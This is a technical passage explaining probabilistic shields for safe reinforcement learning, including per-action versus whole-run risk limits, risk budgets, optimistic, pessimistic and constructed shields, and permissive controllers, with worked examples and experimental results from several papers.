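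The relative shield was also strict in their experiments with a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a battery-powered device. All four models had a policy with zero risk, so the shield allowed no risky choice, whatever the value of δ. The researchers therefore also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between risks instead of their ratio. In many cases it either behaved like a classical shield or had no effect. For the battery-powered device, an agent trained only for reward had a violation probability of 0.479 both without a shield and with the additive shield, even for a limit of 0.01.

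### Assuming the worst later choices

An obvious repair is to limit the worst-case risk that Jansen and colleagues considered, which assumes the worst later choices instead of the safest.

In the four-step chain, the worst later choice is always B. This gives the following risks:

| Step | Worst-case risk of A | Worst-case risk of B | λ = 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.344 | neither |
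| 2 | 0.19 | 0.271 | neither |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.19 | only A |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | both |

A cannot fail, but its worst-case risk at step 1 is 0.271 because the agent might choose B at all three later steps. The shield therefore allows no action at the first two steps, although the agent could finish the run without any risk by always choosing A. If the shield falls back on A at those steps, the total risk stays within 0.1, but the agent can choose B only at the last step. The shield thus blocks the agent from choosing B at step 1 and A from then on, which would also keep the total within 0.1.

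In most environments, bad choices carry more risk than they do in this chain. PAC-MAN can usually run into a ghost, and a drone can fly into the nearest building. Over a long enough horizon, the worst-case risk of nearly every action is therefore close to 1, and the shield allows almost none of them. If an action does pass at the start of a run, no later choice can push the total risk above λ, so the agent doesn't need a shield for the rest of that run.

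A less drastic fix would be to assume that the agent makes the worst choices the shield allows. In the chain, the shield could allow B only at step 1, or only at step 3. Researchers call such a selection a permissive policy if every way of choosing among the allowed actions meets the limit. But the shield then cannot evaluate each state separately, because allowing B at one step means blocking it at the others. Heck and colleagues note that finding the best selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Könighofer and colleagues add that permissive policies tend to be conservative.

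### Why no shield can have both guarantees

More computing power would not remove the conflict. For a whole-run limit ν, the two guarantees of the classical shield would become:

- Whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of a violation with the shield is at most ν.
- If the agent's policy already meets the limit by itself, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both properties. Their example has five states. For ν = 0.5, the run begins with a random step to the left or right branch, each with probability 0.5. In either branch, the agent can choose a safe action, which ends the run without a violation, or a fatal one, which always causes a violation.

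| Choice in the left branch | Choice in the right branch | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| fatal | fatal | 1 |

Suppose a shield allows every policy that meets the limit of 0.5. The policy that chooses the fatal action only on the left meets this limit, so the shield must allow that action on the left. For the same reason, it must allow the fatal action on the right. The shield therefore also allows the policy in the last row, which chooses the fatal action on both sides and causes a violation in every run.

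The shield cannot distinguish these policies in time. When the agent reaches the left branch and picks the fatal action, the shield has access only to the path so far and the current choice. Distinguishing the policies also requires information about what the agent would have done in the right branch. Remembering the past doesn't help, because the agent has not been in the right branch and will not reach it in this run.

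The proof works for other limits if the first step has more outcomes. For ν = 0.1, the first step causes an immediate violation with probability 0.05, leads to each branch with probability 0.05, and otherwise ends the run safely. A policy with one fatal choice then has a total risk of exactly 0.1, and a policy with two has a total risk of 0.15.

When the limit is 0, a fatal action in either branch breaks it whatever the agent does in the other, so the shield can judge each action separately. This is why the classical shield can have both guarantees. With any positive limit below 1, the risk taken in one branch may reduce the risk allowed in the other.

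A designer therefore has to give up at least one of the two guarantees, and a per-action limit provides neither. With λ = 0.1, it allows a total risk of 0.344 in the four-step chain. With λ = 0.5, it blocks the fatal action in both branches of Heck's example, which interferes with two policies that meet the limit. A shield can still keep the total risk within the limit by tracking a risk budget through the run or recording the agent's earlier choices, but this makes the shield more complicated.

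### Why many shields still use a limit on each action

Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. both state that their shields, which limit the risk of each action, ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. A shield without memory needs one number for each action in each state, and it can compute all of them before the agent starts. A table that distinguished every possible past would be far too large, since even a choice between two actions at each of 100 steps gives 2<sup>100</sup> sequences.

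This is a good argument against storing every possible history separately, but a short summary of the history is sometimes enough. In the four-step chain, the shield would only need to store whether the agent has already chosen B.

Per-action limits are also easy to use, for example with Pranger and Könighofer's Python library, and fast to check during a run. Heck and colleagues measured 2,200 to 3,000 decisions per second for the relative shield, including simulation time, on models with up to 87,000 states. The shield needed at most about 14 megabytes of extra memory.

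Limiting the risk of each action still often prevents most violations. Brorholt and colleagues gave one shield the true transition probabilities and a threshold of 0.05 for an agent near a gravity well. The shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 4.5%, although the bound for a long episode was nearly 100%. The bound describes an agent that takes the maximum permitted risk at every step, but most agents spend much of their time in places where no action is very risky.

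How much an additive shield reduces the risk depends on the agent. In one of Heck's drone models, with a limit of 0.2, the shield reduced the crash probability from 0.962 to 0.052 for an agent that acted at random. For an agent trained only for reward, the shield blocked no actions, and the crash probability stayed at 0.240, above the limit.

Training can make an agent seek out the risks that the shield permits. Suppose that in the four-step chain, the agent earns a point each time it survives B and nothing for A. Choosing B once earns 0.9 points on average, and choosing it every time earns about 3.1. Unless the penalty for failing is large enough, a successful learning algorithm will learn to choose B every time, which the shield allows and which fails in 34.4% of runs.

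Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, a model checker can compute the policy's total risk before deployment, as Brorholt and colleagues did with PRISM for their final policies. If the total is too high, the designer can lower λ and train again. However, this does not limit accidents during training, when shields are supposed to be most useful.

### When the model is wrong

All these calculations assume a correct model. If B fails with probability 0.12 but the model gives 0.1, choosing B even once breaks a limit of 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield also cannot help if a vision system misclassifies an object. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the probabilities are estimated from data. They used two versions each of three environments, including PAC-MAN, and took between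 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields limit the risk of the whole run, so the results cannot be explained by per-action risks adding up. With small and moderate samples, shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required level of safety, even though the agents often earned high rewards. Shields that used intervals around the estimates met the required level, but they reduced the reward somewhat when data was scarce. In a slippery version of PAC-MAN, the smallest samples gave intervals too wide to build a shield. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, so the exact values are rough, but the direction is what one would expect, because an action that causes a crash with probability 0.1 has a 35% chance of causing none in 10 samples. A shield that uses the resulting estimate of 0 will treat the action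 as harmless, whereas a 95% confidence interval for the same data reaches up to 0.31.

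## A risk budget carried through the run

In the four-step chain, an agent with a whole-run limit of 0.1 can choose the risky action B once. To enforce this limit, a shield must track how much risk the agent can still take. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a risk budget to the state, a number that starts at the whole-run limit ν and can change at every step. The agent decides how to use the budget, and the shield keeps the agent from exceeding it.

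### How the budget changes

In the enlarged model, each state is a pair (s, q). Here s is a state of the original MDP, and q is the highest probability of a violation that the shield still permits from there. A run starts with q = ν. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and also declares a budget α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The environment then moves to a random next state as usual, and the agent continues with the budget it declared for that state. The shield allows a choice if it meets two conditions:

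$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot \alpha(s') \le q$$

$$\alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \quad \text{for every } s'$$

The sum is the average budget after the step, which may not exceed the present budget. In the other condition, β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ over an unlimited number of steps. The designer computes this bound beforehand by interval iteration. The condition stops the agent from entering a state with a budget too small for even the safest policy.

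For an unsafe state, β is 1, so the agent has to set aside a budget of 1 for it. In the four-step chain with ν = 0.1, action B leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1, so choosing B uses 0.1 · 1 = 0.1, the whole budget. An agent that survives B continues with a budget of 0 and can choose only A from then on. Action A carries no risk, so an agent that chooses A keeps its budget of 0.1. The agent can therefore choose B at any one of the four steps.

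With ν = 0.2, the agent has (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.111 left after surviving B once and about 0.012 after surviving it twice. This is too little to choose B a third time with certainty. But the agent may choose at random between actions, and the first condition then applies to the average over them. It can therefore choose B a third time with probability 0.123, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2.

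An agent may need to choose randomly to get the most reward within its risk budget. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 in which the best policy takes each of two actions half the time. A classical shield would block the riskier action altogether. The agent never needs to mix more than two actions, because the budget adds only one linear inequality to its choice.

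### Why the upper bound must be inductive

Even if every β(s) is a correct upper bound, the agent can reach a state where no choice meets both conditions. In the three-state drone model, the lowest risk is 0 in *open* and 0.25 in *near*, so β values of 0.1 in *open* and 0.25 in *near* are correct upper bounds. But a drone that arrives in *near* with a budget of 0.25 has no allowed action, because retreating needs at least 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.25 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.31, and holding its position needs 0.325.

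Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require β to be inductive, which means that for every state s that is not unsafe,

$$\min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot \beta(s') \le \beta(s)$$

An agent with the smallest permitted budget, q = β(s), then always has an allowed choice. It can take the action with the lowest sum and declare α(s′) = β(s′) for every next state. In the example, β(*near*) would have to be at least 0.325 because the value in *open* is too high.

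The upper values from interval iteration are inductive, since another round can only lower them or leave them unchanged.

### Splitting the budget between two branches

The two-branch example with ν = 0.5 shows why the agent has to declare its budgets in advance. Each branch has probability 0.5, so the first condition is 0.5 · α(left) + 0.5 · α(right) ≤ 0.5, which means the two budgets can add up to at most 1. In each branch, the agent may choose the fatal action with a probability up to that branch's budget.

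Suppose the fatal action also earns a reward of 10 on the left and 4 on the right, and the safe action earns nothing. Three of the possible splits are:

| Budget on the left | Budget on the right | What the agent may do | Highest total risk | Highest average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fatal action only on the left | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | fatal action only on the right | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | fatal action half the time in each branch | 0.5 | 3.5 |

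All three use the whole budget, and the agent has to learn that the first one pays best.

The split shows what the agent could have done in the other branch, which is information an ordinary shield lacks. If the agent declared (1, 0), the shield would have allowed only the safe action on the right. The agent has to declare both numbers before the random step, so it can't claim a budget of 1 in whichever branch it reaches.

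Hamel-De le Court and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that add the accumulated safety cost to the state, which records only past risk. In the two-branch example, this cost is 0 in both branches when the agent has to choose, so the agent cannot use it to decide how to divide the remaining risk between the branches.

The method doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the run so far and the agent's current choice of action. This shield also receives the split. If β is exact, the shield leaves any policy that meets the limit unchanged when the agent declares as its split, for each next state, the probability that the policy will cause a violation from there.

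### Why the total risk stays within the limit

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model keeps the probability of a violation at or below ν. A memoryless policy chooses its action based only on the current pair (s, q). In the original MDP, the same policy may act differently on two visits to the same state, because its budget may have changed.

The proof considers the probability w<sub>n</sub>(s, q) that the policy reaches an unsafe state within n steps from (s, q), and shows that it never exceeds q. With n = 0, it is 0 in every safe state. In an unsafe state it is 1, but the budget there is also 1. If the claim holds for n steps, it also holds for n + 1, because

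$$w_{n+1}(s,q) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot w_n(s',\alpha(s')) \le \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot \alpha(s') \le q$$

The first inequality uses the claim for n steps, and the second is the shield's condition on the average budget. If the agent chooses at random between actions, the same calculation works with the average over them. As n grows, w<sub>n</sub> approaches the probability that a violation ever happens, so this probability is also at most q, which is ν at the start of the run.

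In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the guarantee to every policy that follows the shield's rules, including policies that use the whole past. The guarantee therefore holds during training even if the learning algorithm updates the policy in the middle of an episode, because the resulting behaviour is that of a policy with memory.

### How much reward the shield gives up

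If β is exact, the shield does not reduce the achievable expected reward any further than the limit itself does. The best policy in the enlarged model earns as much expected reward as the best policy, with or without memory, that meets the limit in the original MDP. Linear programming can also solve this kind of problem under certain assumptions, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider it hard to scale.

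In practice, β is slightly too high. The best reward under the shield still approaches the true optimum as β approaches the exact values, provided some policy has a total risk strictly below ν (Slater's condition). The condition fails, for example, if the drone starts in *near* with ν = 0.25, exactly the lowest risk it can achieve. After five rounds, interval iteration gives an upper bound of 0.25024, which is more than the initial budget, so the designer can't build the shield, even though a drone that always retreats meets the limit.

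The later paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also limits the loss for a given error in β. If β is too high by at most e in any state, and the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the expected loss is at most

$$2B \cdot \frac{e}{e + \nu - \beta(s_0)}$$

where s<sub>0</sub> is the initial state. With B = 1, ν = 0.05, β(s<sub>0</sub>) = 0.01 and an error of 0.001, the loss is at most about 0.05. If β(s<sub>0</sub>) were 0.0499, the same error would give a bound of about 1.8, which says almost nothing. A designer who sets the limit close to the lowest achievable risk therefore needs very accurate values.

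When the shield uses a smaller safety-relevant model, this result also requires that the run in the smaller model determine the run in the full one. Suppose a drone is sent to one of two destinations at random on each flight, and the smaller model leaves the destination out. The best policy might take twice the permitted risk on flights to one destination and none on flights to the other. But the shield cannot distinguish the flights, so it gives them all the same budget. The limit still holds, but the drone may earn less reward.

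### Experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six environments:

| Environment | States in the safety model | Limit ν | Maximum episode length | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, first version | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, second version | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, first version | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
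| Bridge crossing, second version | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| PAC-MAN | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent loses a point whenever a data buffer is empty. It can fill the buffer quickly or slowly, and choosing the fast option more than 20 times in an episode counts as a violation. In the colour-bomb grids, the agent must reach a coloured zone without stepping on a bomb, and in the second version the zones that give a reward change at random. In the bridge environments, it must get past a field of lava. In PAC-MAN, the agent collects coins while avoiding one ghost, and the safety model leaves out the coins.

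The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The researchers compared PPO with the shield against plain PPO and two methods that try to learn a safe policy without a shield. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes violations and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. CPO (constrained policy optimization) restricts each update to keep estimated violations within the limit.

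With the shield, the agent kept to the limit in every environment, during and after training. In the colour-bomb and bridge environments, it reached an average reward at or near the maximum of 1. In media streaming, where safety and reward conflict, it improved but still lost some points. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the limit, but neither reached a good reward in all the environments.

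Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that these two methods learn slowly under very strict limits, so they ran more tests with ν = 0.5. CPO found the best policy in the first colour-bomb grid and in media streaming, roughly within the limit, but took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not settle on a good policy in either. On the bridges and in the second colour-bomb grid, neither method converged within a million steps.

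This is strong evidence that the shielded agent can learn to use its budget. But the comparison favored the shield, which had the true transition probabilities, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn what was dangerous by causing violations. The paper does not compare the shield with one that limits the risk of each action, so it doesn't show how much the budget contributed.

The shielded agent usually learned only slightly more slowly than plain PPO. On the bridges it was much slower, because plain PPO ignored the danger and soon learned to go straight up, while the shielded agent had to find the bridge in the first version and a way around the lava in the second. The limit was also very strict there. Each move has a 0.04 probability of going in one of the three other directions, so a move along the edge of the lava has a risk of about 0.013. This exceeds the entire budget of 0.01, so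 the agent could not plan to make such a move in every run.

### Accidents during training

The paper describes training with the shield as free of constraint violations, but this doesn't mean that there are no accidents. The constraint is the limit on the probability, and a policy that causes an accident in 1% of episodes satisfies a limit of 0.01. Over N training episodes, the shield permits up to

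$$N \cdot \nu$$

accidents on average, and chance can produce more. For PAC-MAN, 500,000 training steps make 500 episodes if each lasts the full 1,000 steps, so the shield permits an average of 5 collisions with the ghost. In the first colour-bomb grid, 250 full episodes with ν = 0.05 allow an average of 12.5 explosions. Episodes that end early make room for more episodes, and so for more accidents.

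This hardly matters if the agent trains in a simulator, but for a real drone the designer should choose ν with the whole of training in mind. A limit of 0.0001 per episode would be enough to keep the probability of an accident in 500 episodes below 0.05. With ν = 0, the budget is 0 throughout and the method is almost the same as a classical shield.

### What the budget costs

The budget makes the learning problem larger. Because the budget can take any value between 0 and 1, even an environment with 81 states becomes one with infinitely many, and the agent has to learn how to act with different budgets in the same place. The agent also has to choose how to split the budget at every step, which adds four numbers to its choice on a slippery grid where an action can lead to four cells. A poor split can reduce the reward but never makes the agent unsafe, since the shield checks the conditions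 whatever the split.

The set of allowed choices also changes with the state, the budget and the split, but a neural network needs a fixed set of outputs. In the implementation by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the network therefore picks a split and two actions, a first and a second choice. If the first choice fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent mixes the two, using the first as often as the budget permits. In the four-step chain with a budget of 0.05 and nothing set aside for later steps, an agent whose first choice is B and second choice is A would take each half the time. If neither choice fits, the program averages the allowed mixtures, giving more weight to those closest to the two choices. For their later experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to help choose the splits.

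The shield also needs the safety-relevant transition probabilities or, in the later version, intervals estimated from data. But even a large sample can't prove that a transition never happens, so the user has to specify which transitions are possible or give a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

ProSh works without a model and limits the expected total cost of a run. A neural network learns to estimate the lowest cost that can follow each action. These estimates replace β, so the bound on the total cost depends on their accuracy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the agent stayed safe during training in their experiments.

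ProSh also simplifies how the budget is split. The agent assigns a budget to each action, and a fixed rule gives every possible next state its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. In the two-branch example, this rule always produces (0.5, 0.5), so the agent would earn 3.5 instead of 5. This illustrates why ProSh is proved optimal only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome and the budget doesn't need to be split.

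None of these shields can be added to a finished agent without an extra step, because such an agent chooses actions but not risk budgets. If its policy is known, a model checker can compute the policy's risk from each state and use these values as the splits. This works only if the policy already meets the limit. Otherwise the agent has to learn a new policy in the enlarged model.

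## Shields that remember the agent's earlier choices

A finished agent can't specify how it would split a risk budget, but a shield can still record what the agent has done so far in the run. Heck and colleagues designed several shields that receive the path so far, the agent's choice in every state along it, and the agent's proposed next choice. Each choice is a distribution over actions, so the shield records, for example, that the agent picked a risky action with probability 0.5, as well as which action it then took. If the shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions in that state.

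The record of the agent's earlier choices doesn't include what the agent would have done on other paths, so no shield can both enforce a limit on the whole run and leave unchanged every policy that meets that limit. Two of the new shields, the optimistic and the pessimistic, are based on opposite assumptions about those paths.

### The optimistic shield

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions on every other path. On the actual path, it adds up how much each choice raised the risk above the lowest possible value.

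Let m(s) be the lowest probability of a violation from state s, with no limit on the horizon, and let risk(s, d) be the average risk of the actions in choice d, weighted by their probabilities. The agent has passed through the states s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>t</sub> with the choices d<sub>0</sub> to d<sub>t−1</sub>, and now proposes d<sub>t</sub>. The shield allows this choice if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k \cdot \big(\mathrm{risk}(s_k,d_k) - m(s_k)\big) \le \nu - m(s_0)$$

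Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a run follows this path as far as s<sub>k</sub>, given the agent's choices. The right-hand side is the extra risk that the limit ν permits beyond that of the safest policy.

Heck and colleagues illustrate this with their three-step model, where the agent can avoid the 0.1 probability of failure at the first two steps but not at the third. The lowest total risk is 0.1, so a limit of ν = 0.2 leaves 0.1 for extra risk. Suppose the agent's policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 at the first step. The safe action has a risk of 0.1 and the risky one 0.19, for an average of 0.145. This is 0.045 above the lowest total risk, so the shield allows the choice.

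Now suppose the agent always takes the risky action at the second step. This raises the risk there by 0.09, which the shield multiplies by the probability of the path. That probability is 0.5 if the agent took the safe action first, and 0.45 if it took the risky one and survived. The sum becomes 0.09 or 0.0855, so the shield allows the second risky action in both cases. But the policy's total risk is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.271 = 0.2305, which exceeds the limit. This happens because the shield calculates the sum on each path as if the agent would take the safe second action on the other path.

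The error can be much larger. In the two-branch example with a limit of 0.5, the fatal action adds 0.5 to the sum on either side, so the optimistic shield allows it on both sides and every run ends in a violation.

The optimistic shield works well when there are no other paths for its assumptions to be wrong about. In the four-step chain, an agent that doesn't randomize has only one path on which it survives. With a limit of 0.1, the shield lets it choose B once, at any step. A second B would raise the sum to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield blocks it.

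### The pessimistic shield

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the worst possible choices on every other path, and that it will make them from now on. Let M(s) be the highest probability of a violation from s, and let worst(s, d) be the probability of a violation after choice d if all later choices are the worst ones. The shield allows d<sub>t</sub> if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k \cdot \big(M(s_k) - \mathrm{worst}(s_k,d_k)\big) \ge M(s_0) - \nu$$

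The sum measures how much risk the agent has avoided compared with the most dangerous policy, and the right-hand side is how much it has to avoid.

In the three-step model, the most dangerous policy has a risk of 0.271, so with ν = 0.2 the agent has to reduce the worst-case risk by at least 0.071. If it chooses each action with probability 0.5 at the first step, the worst-case risk is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305. This is a reduction of only 0.0405, so the shield blocks the choice and makes the agent take the safe action. The safe action reduces the worst-case risk by 0.081, to 0.19, so the agent can choose any action at the second step.

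An agent that takes the risky action first and the safe one second also has a total risk of 0.19, but the pessimistic shield doesn't allow this order. In the two-branch example, the shield allows only the safe action in both branches, so the total risk is 0 even though the limit is 0.5.

The pessimistic shield thus keeps the guarantee on total risk but weakens the one on interference. It may change the choices of a policy that meets the limit, but only if some other policy that made the same choices so far would exceed the limit. The optimistic shield never changes a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices on the path so far are consistent with some such policy. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to presuming a policy innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to the reverse. With ν = 0, both behave like a shield that allows only the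 safest actions.

Neither shield has to store the whole path. A running total and the probability of the path so far are enough.

### Saturated shields

A designer who needs the limit to hold would want a shield that leaves less of the allowed risk unused than the pessimistic shield does. A shield is safe if it always keeps the total risk within the limit. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more.

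The two-branch example has infinitely many saturated shields for ν = 0.5. For any number p between 0 and 1, one of them allows the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The total risk is at most 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than another, since each allows policies that the others block. A saturated shield fixes the split between left and right in advance, whereas an agent with a declared budget can choose among the same splits itself.

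Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. For models in which the agent can return to an earlier state, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't provide a way to compute one. They also prove that the pessimistic shield allows only policies that every saturated shield allows, and they conjecture that it allows all such policies. The optimistic shield is the least permissive shield that allows every policy allowed by at least one saturated shield.

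### Building a shield from recorded choices

An algorithm can approximate a saturated shield using records of what the agent has tried to do. Each record consists of a path, the choices made along it, and the choice the agent proposed at its end. Heck and colleagues call this approximation a constructed shield.

1. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions in every state.
2. The program takes the next record and provisionally allows the proposed choice, together with the earlier choices that led to it.
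3. It computes the highest total risk of any policy that the extended shield would allow.
4. If this is at most ν, the addition stays. Otherwise the program discards it and moves on to the next record.

The calculation in the third step resembles value iteration, but it works with paths instead of states and looks for the worst allowed choice instead of the best. Let D(h) be the recorded choices that the shield allows after path h, which ends in state s. The highest risk from there is

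$$V(h) = \max\Big(m(s),\ \max_{d \in D(h)} \sum_{a} d(a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \cdot V(h')\Big)$$

where h′ is the path h extended by the choice d, the action a and the next state s′. If the shield has no recorded choices after h, then V(h) = m(s), because it allows only the safest actions. The program starts with the longest paths and works back to the initial state.

In the three-step model with ν = 0.2, the highest risk is 0.1 at first. Three records might then change the shield as follows:

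| Recorded choice | Highest total risk if added | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action at step 1 | 0.19 | keep |
| Risky action at step 2, after the risky action at step 1 | 0.271 | discard |
| Risky action at step 2, after the safe action at step 1 | 0.19 | keep |

The finished shield lets the agent take the risky action at either step, but not at both. The second step is the only one at which the pessimistic shield would certainly have allowed it.

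Heck and colleagues prove that the constructed shield treats every record it has processed exactly as some saturated shield would. On paths that don't occur in the records, it still allows only the safest actions. It can also allow random mixtures of choices it already allows after the same path, since a mixture is never riskier than the riskiest choice in it.

The order of the records can decide which saturated shield the algorithm approaches. In the two-branch example, suppose the fatal action on the right comes first. Adding it raises the highest total risk to 0.5, so the shield keeps it. Adding the fatal action on the left would then raise the risk to 1, so the shield rejects it. If the fatal action earns 10 on the left and 4 on the right, the agent can earn 2 on average, instead of the 5 it could earn if the left action came first. The algorithm doesn't use rewards and never removes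 a choice to add a better one. Heck and colleagues suggest putting another shield in front to filter out less useful choices before they use up part of the risk limit.

### Why the shield waits until the end of an episode

The records can also come from the agent while it is running. In the online version, the shield initially allows only the safest actions. The first time the agent proposes a particular risky choice, the shield blocks and records it. When the episode ends, the program tries to add the new records and uses the resulting shield for the next episode.

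Checking a new choice immediately, and allowing it if the extended shield is safe, can break the limit even though every version of the shield is safe. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an agent in the two-branch example always proposes the fatal action. If the first episode goes left, the program checks the fatal action there, finds a highest total risk of 0.5 and allows it. The same happens if the episode goes right. The agent therefore causes a violation in the first episode whichever way it goes.

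When the shield is updated only between episodes, the agent must take the safe action in the first episode. If that episode went left, the shield allows the fatal action on the left from the second episode on and keeps blocking it on the right. Each episode's total risk is then at most 0.5. As with declared budgets, the split between the branches must be fixed before the random step.

### Shields without memory and permissive controllers

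Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which allow or block a proposed choice based only on that choice and the current state. If such a shield allows a choice in a state, it allows that choice on every visit, however the agent got there. In the three-step model with ν = 0.2, it can allow the risky action at the first step or at the second, but the agent can't pick the step during the run. But a memoryless shield needs fewer records, because one record of a choice covers every path to the state.

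Such shields are closely related to permissive policies, or permissive controllers, whose allowed actions are safe in any combination and which researchers studied before probabilistic shields existed. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) wanted controllers that would keep working if an action became unavailable during operation. Their method works for MDPs and for games against an opponent.

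Dräger and colleagues compare such controllers by assigning a penalty to each blocked action and choosing the controller with the lowest total. The total can be a plain sum over all states or an expected sum that accounts for how likely the controller is to reach each state. In the two-branch example, a designer could set the penalty for blocking the fatal action to 10 on the left and 4 on the right. The method would then allow the action on the left, whatever order any records came in.

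This global view takes a lot of computation. Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, which is picking the best selection of items for a bag of limited size. They solve it by mixed-integer linear programming, which produces better and better controllers, so a user can stop early and still have one that meets the specification. Controllers that choose the set of allowed actions at random can do even better. In one example, a robot has to reach its goal in at most five moves on average. Always blocking one of its moves incurs a penalty of 1, but allowing both options 30% of the time lowers the penalty to 0.7.

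Permissive controllers also served as a kind of shield for learning agents. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) consider a robot that knows the probabilities in its environment but has to learn how much each action consumes, such as the fuel it uses on different surfaces. Their program computes a safe permissive controller with an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying logical and numerical conditions. The agent then learns which policy within this controller consumes the least. If that policy is not good enough, the program excludes it, computes another permissive controller and lets the agent learn again.

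Junges and colleagues had already noticed that merging safe policies can allow an unsafe one. In their example, two states offer two actions each, and the probability of reaching a bad state may be at most 0.3. Three of the four policies meet this limit, but the fourth has a risk of 0.36. Allowing every action that occurs in any of the three safe policies also allows the fourth. Listing the forbidden combinations of actions instead is impractical because their number can grow exponentially. A chain of 20 such decisions can have 184,756 minimal forbidden combinations.

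The tests used models with 455 to 1,495 states. For a robot that had to avoid a randomly moving janitor, the first permissive controller contained the best safe policy. For the largest model, an explorer that had to stay in radio contact, the lowest cost fell from 163.1 after the first controller to 78.2 after the seventh; the optimum was 72.9. Computing all seven controllers took almost 90 times as long as computing the first.

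Junges and colleagues also found that counting allowed actions can be misleading. A solver can block the way into part of the model and then allow every action there at no risk, so a controller with a high count often leaves the agent little choice. Heck and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by measuring the share of choices the shield allows in situations the agent reaches.

Their memoryless shields add recorded choices one at a time, which avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the best selection overall, but the result again depends on the order of the choices. Memoryless shields can also be too strict. An earlier shield for models with probability intervals gradually expands the set of allowed actions in each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as safe but overly conservative. As a compromise, Heck and colleagues propose sliding-window shields, which remember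 only the last few steps, but have not yet tested them.

### Comparing the shields on four models

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a device that must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model, they tested a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. The limits were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 elsewhere. They published the code, the original results and a demonstration of how to use the shields for other purposes in *Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026).

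One shield in the comparison uses an additive threshold, which allows a choice if its risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by no more than a set amount. The optimistic shield adds up this difference over the run, whereas the additive shield considers each decision separately. In the three-step model, an additive threshold of 0.1 allows the risky action twice, since its risk exceeds the lowest by 0.09 each time. The total risk is then 0.271.

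The difference was greatest for the greedy agent in the battery-powered device. The table gives the probability of a violation, with the share of choices allowed in brackets:

| Limit ν | Additive threshold | Constructed online | Constructed offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79.0%) | 0.010 (79.2%) | 0.009 (79.4%) |
| 0.05 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (83.9%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.044 (84.4%) |
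| 0.2 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.062 (87.0%) | 0.097 (90.8%) | 0.155 (92.4%) |

The additive shield never intervened, while all three constructed shields stayed within the limit. But a shield that permitted only the safest actions already allowed 77.1% of this agent's choices without any violations, so with a limit of 0.01 the constructed shields gained only about two percentage points. The gain was much larger for the greedy agent in the smaller drone model with a limit of 0.2, where the offline shield raised the share of allowed choices from 20.7% to 65.6%.

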